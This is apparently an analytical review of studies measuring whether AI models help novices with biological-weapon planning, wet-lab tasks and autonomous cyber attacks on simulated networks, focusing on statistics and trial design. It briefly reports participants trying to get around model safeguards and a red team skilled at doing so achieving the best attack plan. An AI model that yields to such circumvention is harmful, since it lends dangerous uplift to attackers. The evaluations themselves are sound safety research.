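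Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered six of the sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks. They usually did one task each, either with or without models.

With models, accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

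On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with models on a test of molecular biology techniques, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts only 15 to 30, so the results do not show that a novice with a model would beat an expert given the same time.

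Models working alone often did better than novices who used them:

| Question set | Novices with models | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that users trusted the models too little. About 83% of users tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If the novices rejected correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones, the formula above would explain the gap. They were also at a disadvantage not shown in the table, because they had to choose between models without knowing which was best, while the researchers could see afterwards which had done best. About half of the users expressed uncertainty when models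 disagreed.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, points the other way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured problems. This evidence is weak because the study used only 18 questions, with one participant on each, and a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. A confident mistake affects one question in a written test but could waste weeks of work in a laboratory, particularly if the failure only shows up later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer may hold back a malicious user more than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere.

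The longest task, which had six sequential parts and took up to 13 hours, showed no uplift. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, so the comparison group already had the main thing a model might have helped them find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is better evidence that uplift depends on what the comparison group has than that it shrinks over long tasks.

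Uplift varied widely across the shorter coding tasks. Models raised the average score on one from 16.7% to 77.8%, but everyone scored zero on another, with or without a model. If someone had to complete both tasks, the large gain on the first would not help them succeed.

### Anthropic's planning trials

People answering a set of questions learn part of the plan from the questions themselves. Anthropic also runs trials in which people must write the plan or protocol on their own.

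*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with people. But Anthropic wanted to know whether that model could replace or greatly speed up experts, and trials with novices would not have settled that. The review notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds.

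The virology trial for Mythos Preview, earlier in 2026, counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin a protocol. According to *Section 2*, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Working alone, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long-form virology tasks, above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. These tasks differed from the trial's, so comparing the results does not show how much performance was lost when people used the model. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a high score for the model means a person using it can produce a usable protocol.

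An average number of critical failures is hard to turn into a success rate. If one such failure is enough to ruin a protocol, going from an average of 6.6 to 4.3 matters only if more people have none. If failures occurred at random, with the same average for everyone, about 0.14% of people would have none at an average of 6.6 and about 1.4% at an average of 4.3. A 35% drop in failures would then mean a tenfold uplift in flawless protocols, and a small trial would probably produce none with either model. In practice some people are much better than others, so the true numbers could be very different. Anthropic could help by publishing how many failures each participant had.

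In a second trial for Mythos Preview, on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Requiring both makes sense because a model can greatly improve a plan without making it likely to succeed.

Anthropic's 2025 trial is better documented. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and had substantially fewer critical failures.

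With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the average a lot. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although OpenAI had published a larger one in 2024.

### The 2024 studies by OpenAI and RAND

These trials follow the pattern of two earlier studies. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results can't be used to estimate current uplift, but the arguments about how to interpret those results still apply.

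OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, and it was higher on almost all of the tasks. Students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it on the magnification and formulation tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time.

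Experts may have gained more than the students because they asked more detailed questions, or because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students spent time trying to get around the ordinary version's safeguards. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Answers written with GPT-4 were also more complete, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI was unsure how to interpret this, because models write long answers and people don't always write down everything they find. Some of the measured uplift may therefore have come from fuller write-ups.

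OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. Because running many tests at once produces some apparent effects by chance, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of tests. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the rise in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless and inappropriate, because the study's obvious purpose was to find out whether a model makes people more accurate. He added that each condition had only 25 people, and that failing to find an effect does not prove there isn't one.

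Marcus has the better argument about the correction. A study with one main question, chosen in advance, does not need a stricter threshold just because the researchers also looked at other things. OpenAI wrote that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm. But the estimated gain is 0.88 points with or without the correction. OpenAI did not know how much a gain of that size would raise anyone's chance of making a threat, and a significance test cannot determine this.

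In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave people far more time. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, and each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a model from 2023. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility.

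The overall score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 and 1 gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because it got the biology wrong and then planned the operation around its mistakes. Its overall score was 2.37.

Plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. However, they compared only four plans with eight. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the study could have missed a moderate uplift. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet.

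The choice of team members seemed to matter more than access to a model. RAND added three teams to one scenario and gave them all access to models. Two that knew little about biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Its score may also be too high, because the experts did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that had lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

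Users' impressions were a poor guide here too. One team said it had got the information it needed from its model, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the original 12.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies may have overstated their conclusions, since OpenAI had tested only access to information and RAND had tested only plans. Walsh also wanted to know why the plans would fail. Two plans with the same low score can have different faults, and a later model might fix one plan's faults but not the other's.

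### A written plan is also a sub-task

Nobody carries out the plans in any of these trials. Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning. Planning covers more of the activity than a single troubleshooting question does, but these trials still measure uplift on only one sub-task.

By the chain rule, the chance of success is the chance of having a workable plan multiplied by the chance of then carrying it out. The risk ratio for plans equals the risk ratio for the whole activity only if people with workable plans are equally likely to carry them out whether or not they had access to a model, and there is little reason to expect this.

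Suppose that 5 in 100 people can write a workable plan without a model and that 40% of those five can carry it out, so 2 in 100 succeed. With a model, 20 in 100 write a workable plan, a risk ratio of 4. The effect on the whole activity depends on who does the work and what help they have:

| How people with a model carry out their plans | Successes per 100 people | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, and the 15 people who needed the model to plan succeed only 4% of the time | 2.6 | 1.3 |
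| With trained staff, who succeed 40% of the time | 8 | 4 |
| With the model's help during the work, and everyone succeeds 60% of the time | 12 | 6 |

The first row is another case of mixed ability. People who can write a workable plan without AI probably have laboratory skills that those who can't write one lack. In the last row, the model also helps people solve problems as they come up, which a test of written plans doesn't measure. People can also correct a bad plan once they start work, so someone whose plan would fail as written might still succeed.

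*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, points out that a novice could design a protocol with AI and have trained people or an automated laboratory carry it out, which is the situation in the second row. Uplift on written tasks would matter much more in that case, and the commentary calls for an experiment that tests this combination directly. For a novice who has to do the work alone, we also need to know how often people with a model's advice succeed at the bench, which the trial by Hong and colleagues measured.

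## Laboratory trials: separate tasks and the combined result

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI advice helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

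Most of the volunteers were undergraduates. About half studied a subject related to biology, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual filters for hazardous requests. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks. For the internet group, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. They let people read online forums but not post questions.

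Each volunteer worked alone on five tasks:

- Pipetting: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately.
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer.
- Molecular cloning: joining supplied pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small circular DNA molecules.
- Virus production: using cells and supplied plasmids to make a harmless virus.
- RNA quantification: measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

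Volunteers knew the goal of each task but had no protocol. They had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked. The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance as the share of volunteers who succeeded at all three.

### Results for each task and for the core tasks together

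Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models succeeded at all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues state the success rates for this outcome and for cell culture. The other rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios they published, and match the rounded figures in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

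| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because having a model may have affected who kept attending. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

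### Testing the product rule

The same people could attempt all three core tasks, so we can compare the combined result with the one we would have predicted from the success rate on each task.

| | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all three task rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Product of cloning and virus production only | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

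The second row is the fairer prediction. The organisers let people attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate for virus production already counts people who failed at cell culture as failures. Multiplying by the cell culture rate counts them twice.

Both predictions are still too low. The fairer one implies about two successes in each group, but there were five without models and four with them. This error would be expected if some people are better at everything. All nine people who completed the core tasks were among the 23 who produced virus, so 39% of the virus producers also succeeded at cloning, compared with 13% of the other 130 people. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, an overlap of nine or more people would occur about one time in 200.

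Dropouts count as failing every task they had not completed, which explains a small part of this overlap. Even among the 128 regular attenders, 41% of those who produced virus succeeded at cloning, compared with 16% of the rest.

Hong and colleagues' statistical models also suggest that general ability mattered. A model that gave each participant their own skill level predicted results much better than one that ignored differences between people. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of success at cell culture, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference.

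It is harder to tell whether the product rule predicted the uplift correctly. The rule predicted a risk ratio of 1.3 or 1.6. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62) includes both predictions. If two more people with models had completed the core tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

People with models produced virus more often than the internet group, but a smaller share of those who did so also succeeded at cloning (four of 14, compared with five of nine). Perhaps the models helped weaker participants produce virus but not succeed at cloning. Uplift at one task would then have added few completions, as in the earlier example where a model mainly helped unskilled people. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

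Active Site's simpler explanation is that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each, so very few people succeed and one or two lucky ones can change the result. Active Site is right about the effect of luck, but multiplying the separate success rates gives about two or three completions in the whole trial, and there were nine.

### What the combined result rules out

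The group with models had a completion rate on the core tasks 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. So the models probably did not raise completion by more than about 7 points for these novices in these conditions. But because the baseline was low, a gain of that size could still double the completion rate.

The trial was likely to miss such an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by a standard calculation.

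In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues fitted a single model to all five tasks, which pulled the estimate for each task towards the average. The estimated risk ratio was about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical laboratory task of this kind, and 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the three core tasks.

The upper limit of 2.62 is for one task, so the uplift for a longer activity could be higher. If someone needed to complete three independent tasks and a model gave a risk ratio of 1.4 on each, the ratio for completing all three would be about 2.7.

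The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the analysis uses results from the other tasks to revise the low result for cloning upward. That is reasonable if models help to a similar degree with every task, but less so if they were especially bad at cloning, as the participants' conversations with the models suggest.

### Progress through intermediate steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site counts the steps differently in its summary and reports that the group was ahead at 16 of 17.

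This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had already passed the first three, so a lead at the start tends to continue. The same people also did all four tasks. Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, which avoided treating the steps as separate evidence. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

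Early progress did not always lead to completion. In cloning, 22 people with models and 18 without made at least one acceptable plasmid, but only 12 and 14, respectively, made both without errors. An evaluator who measured only the first plasmid would have reported a risk ratio of 1.21, while the ratio for the full task was 0.85.

Participants could also succeed without reaching every milestone. The milestone for virus production measured how many cells had taken up the supplied DNA. Ten people with models reached it, but 14 produced enough virus to succeed, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. This may be partly because Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required after the trial, before they knew which participants had used models. An estimate that required people to pass the milestone would have missed those successes, just as the milestone method missed AI agents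 that took unexpected routes.

### What people predicted beforehand

Hong and colleagues had to predict the success rates to decide how many volunteers they needed. They also commissioned forecasts from outsiders. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts below are medians.

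| | Internet only | With models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The planners did not simply multiply the task rates. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production, which raised the predicted completion rate without models from 13.0% to 18.8%. Their mistake was in the rates they started with:

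| | Assumed, internet only | Observed | Assumed, with models | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |

The planners predicted almost exactly how often people would succeed at cell culture without models. They greatly overestimated how often people would succeed at the other two tasks, and they expected models to help most with cloning, where models gave no gain. No method of combining the rates could have corrected these errors. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, so even careful preparation may not give good estimates of what novices can do.

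The trial shows that forecasters expected too many additional successes, but it doesn't show that they overestimated how much a model multiplies the chance of success. All the predicted gains in percentage points are above the confidence interval's upper limit of 6.9, although the superforecasters' prediction is only just above it. But all the predicted ratios are below the upper limit for the ratio, 2.62.

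Virologists' estimates of the success rates were the least accurate, but the ratio between their two median estimates was closest to the observed ratio. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. People who know a technique well may forget how hard it is for a beginner, which would lead them to overestimate both success rates.

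After seeing the results, forecasters expected that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most also thought that success at these tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus. If they are right, the trial is a good proxy for the whole activity, but nobody has measured the correlation.

### Why gains on written questions did not carry over

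When Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology questions on a computer, models from the same period multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 4.16. The effect in the laboratory was much smaller.

The risk ratios differ partly because the success rate without models limits how high the ratio can go. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people without models were right about 5% of the time, so the ratio could have been as high as 20. In the laboratory, 55.3% succeeded at cell culture without models, which limits the ratio to 1.8. The observed ratio of 1.25 means there were about 30% fewer failures with models. This limit cannot explain the results on the other core tasks, where more than 80% of people without models failed, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

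The two studies also recruited people with different backgrounds. Most people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, while half of the laboratory volunteers were studying a subject related to biology. Models may help people less if they already know the terminology. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but they could have missed a moderate difference.

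#### How well people used the models

The volunteers may not have used the models as well as they could have. Everyone had four hours of training, and people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR points out that a trial measures the model's ability combined with people's skill at using it, so it may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

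However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. This is weak evidence, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. To find out whether training matters, researchers would have to assign it at random.

#### Wrong advice about cloning

Hong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the models gave bad advice. They found that people could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

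*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them with a 2026 model that got both right.

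In the trial, better advice on cloning alone could have raised the completion rate by a factor of at most 3.5. Fourteen people with models produced virus, and four of them also succeeded at cloning. If all 14 had succeeded at cloning, the completion rate would have risen from 5.2% to 18.2%. Calculating the limit from the average cloning success rate of 15.6% gives a factor of 6.4, which is too high because the people who produced virus were better than average at cloning. In practice the gain would be smaller than 3.5-fold, since someone with the right DNA fragments can still make mistakes at the bench.

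#### Skills that text teaches poorly

People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. If so, the internet group already had the best resource for learning these skills, and models could add little.

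But the results fit poorly with the idea that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Many experts think people need a mentor to learn cell culture, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and it was the task with the clearest sign of help from models. Cloning had the worst result for models, even though it required people to choose the right fragments before they started at the bench, which looks more like something a model could do for them.

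This gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's argument that people overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. It doesn't refute Ouagrham-Gormley, who was writing about whole weapons programmes, where people also have to manage a team and produce material in quantity.

#### Questions written by experts

Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices get less out of models than benchmark scores imply, because experts write the questions. The changes in the volunteers' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think that the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

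Wrong advice about cloning is the best supported of these explanations, because researchers could see the errors in the conversations. It also has the clearest implication for newer models, since a developer can correct bad advice more easily than a user's lack of experience. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a moderate uplift in the combined result, but the low number does not explain why the gains on individual tasks were so much smaller than on written questions.

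### Three tasks are not a complete run

Nobody in the trial carried out one continuous project, although Active Site describes the main outcome as end-to-end. The organisers supplied the plasmids for virus production, so participants didn't need to use anything they had made in the cloning task. For safety, Hong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose products would not combine into anything hazardous.

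Of the 23 people who produced virus, 14 never completed the cloning task. In a continuous project, they would have had to obtain the DNA in some other way. Those who did succeed at cloning would have had less time for virus production, because they would have had to finish cloning first, whereas in the trial people could work on both tasks at once.

The organisers also provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified the cloning. According to Active Site, the virus was easier to make than influenza. These conditions suggest that fewer than 6% of similar novices would complete a real project in 156 hours.

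Volunteers could not ask anyone for advice, work together or study the tasks outside their sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker might not face these limits. The time limit also matters for the separate tasks. RNA quantification had the lowest success rate, but the organisers did not release it until the 23rd session, so volunteers had less than half of the trial to attempt it.

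The effect of these conditions on uplift is less clear than their effect on success rates. A model might be more useful in a continuous project because it could help plan the order of the work and trace a failure to an earlier step, or less useful if one wrong recommendation ruins everything that follows.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), did use a continuous task. Its ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with no laboratory experience. Over three days, they had to put a supplied plasmid into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. Each day's work depended on the previous day's. Five people had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

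On the first attempt, four of the five people in the internet group passed the first day, one of those four passed the second, and that person passed the third. Multiplying these rates gives 80% × 25% × 100%, or 20%, which is the share who finished. With ChatGPT, the rates were 100%, 60% and 100%, and 60% finished. The product equals the share who finished because each rate after the first counts only people who had passed the previous day with their own bacteria.

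People who failed could try again, and the researchers later tested whether the finished samples contained the protein. The uplift depends heavily on which result they count:

| | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Final test detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

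With only five people in each group, even the threefold difference could easily be luck. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what novices can do alone.

The pilot is more informative about how to run such studies. Seven people finished all three days, but the final test detected none of the intended protein in two of their samples. The daily checks had mostly measured whether bacteria grew, and bacteria can grow without making the protein. Multiplying the daily pass rates would therefore overestimate how often people made it.

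Early volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting. It sometimes told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because uplift is then easier to see. The drawback appeared in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where so few people in either group completed the core tasks that researchers could not tell a moderate benefit from none. A very hard task is useful for detecting a model that makes novices competent, but researchers also need easier parts of the task to measure smaller effects.

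The Los Alamos researchers also suggest dividing a protocol into segments and letting people start each one even if they failed the last. This gives more data about late steps, but people then work with good materials instead of their own flawed products. Researchers could study both situations by having everyone attempt the continuous task first, then supplying good materials for the next segment to anyone who fails.

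### Work at the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has reported larger effects, but for different outcomes. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory.

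This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' much smaller estimates, because many people who write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out. The AI Security Institute also uses written protocols for its headline measure of progress in chemistry and biology, which compares models' protocols to those of experts with PhDs.

Transformer also reports that, in the institute's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. The first finding is evidence of uplift only if similar novices without a model succeeded less often. That comparison is necessary because novices may succeed at hard tasks anyway, as most people in Hong and colleagues' internet group did at cell culture, which experts consider hard. The second finding is relevant to people who could otherwise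 ask an expert, but most novices could not.

### Evidence on 2026 models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The models that Hong and colleagues tested are more than a year old, so the results should not reassure anyone about current models. The baseline will probably stay valid for longer, because it measures what novices can do with ordinary internet resources.

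The closest evidence comes from tests of the models' advice. SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model chose the right DNA fragments, which suggests that one known obstacle has become smaller. This is still a sub-task result. To estimate uplift from it, researchers would need to know how many people failed at cloning because of bad advice and how many would have failed anyway.

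OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that benchmarks based on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Using raw data makes the test more realistic in one important respect, because people need to know what went wrong before they can retry a failed step. But the tasks don't require a novice to collect the data or act on the agents' interpretation.

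Researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with the same tasks and newer models. METR notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Funding may also be easier to find in Britain, where the government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A repeat should include enough people to measure the combined result, and at least some of them should have to make virus with the DNA they assembled themselves.

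## Cyber attacks and self-replication: single steps and complete runs

Evaluators can run a complete cyber attack repeatedly, which is rarely possible with a biological project. They build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, and restore it to its starting state after each run. An AI agent does all the work, so they don't have to recruit or train volunteers. One long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Ten such runs cost less than $1,000, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

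If evaluators run an agent enough times, they can measure how often it completes the whole attack and compare that rate with its scores on separate skills. These tests measure what an agent can do alone, not the uplift it would give a person.

### Isolated exercises and complete ranges

Earlier cyber tests stayed within a single exercise. Evaluators using Cybench, whose scores some risk models take as an input, could give the agent only the goal, or they could lead it towards the exercise's hidden string through a series of smaller questions and score each answer. The guided version helped evaluators tell weak models apart when few could finish an exercise. But each question also showed the agent what to look for next, and even a whole exercise covers only a small part of an intrusion.

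AISI now uses both isolated tasks and ranges. The isolated tasks test skills such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a program does without its source code. In AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a company's network and has to take it over completely. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines in four sections of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run ends when the agent finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

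In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. AISI published more results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and in July, with its American counterpart, CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

| Model | Reported | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
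| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 |

The two results for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early tests used an internal version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Each version had only ten runs, so the gap between three and six completions could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

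### Testing whether the steps are equally hard

The average number of steps can be used to predict how often an agent should finish, if we assume that all the steps are equally hard and that a run stops at its first failure. This is the same idea as Ord's constant failure rate, with steps in place of minutes. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes at least one step with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. Its average number of steps is therefore:

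p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

This sum equals 16 when p is about 95.3%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then p³², or 22%, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about one run in five.

It finished none of its ten runs. If its true completion rate were 22%, that would still happen about 9% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the steps differ in difficulty. The same assumptions also predict how far unfinished runs should get on average, which provides a second check.

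| Model | Implied success per step | Predicted completion | Observed completion | Predicted steps in unfinished runs | Observed steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3% | 22% | 0% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.8% | 25% | 10% | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 97.6% | 46% | 30% | 13.5 | 17.7 |

The observed figures for unfinished runs come from the published averages. For example, ten runs of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, an average of 17.7 each.

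All three models finished less often than predicted, and their unfinished runs got further than predicted. We would expect both results if the early steps are easy and one or more of the later ones are hard. Suppose Mythos Preview succeeded at the 19th step 30% of the time and always succeeded at every other step it reached. It would finish 30% of its runs and average 22.2 steps, which is very close to its actual record. Several moderately hard steps could produce similar numbers, and ten runs per model are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

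The most capable US models show the same pattern. Completing an average of 28.5 steps per run implies a success rate of 99.3% per step and 80% for full runs, but the two best models finished 60% and 70% of their runs.

If we don't assume that all steps are equally difficult, an average of 16 steps out of 32 is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 50%. An agent that always gets stuck after step 16 has this average and never finishes. An agent that fails at the first step in half its runs and completes the other half has the same average.

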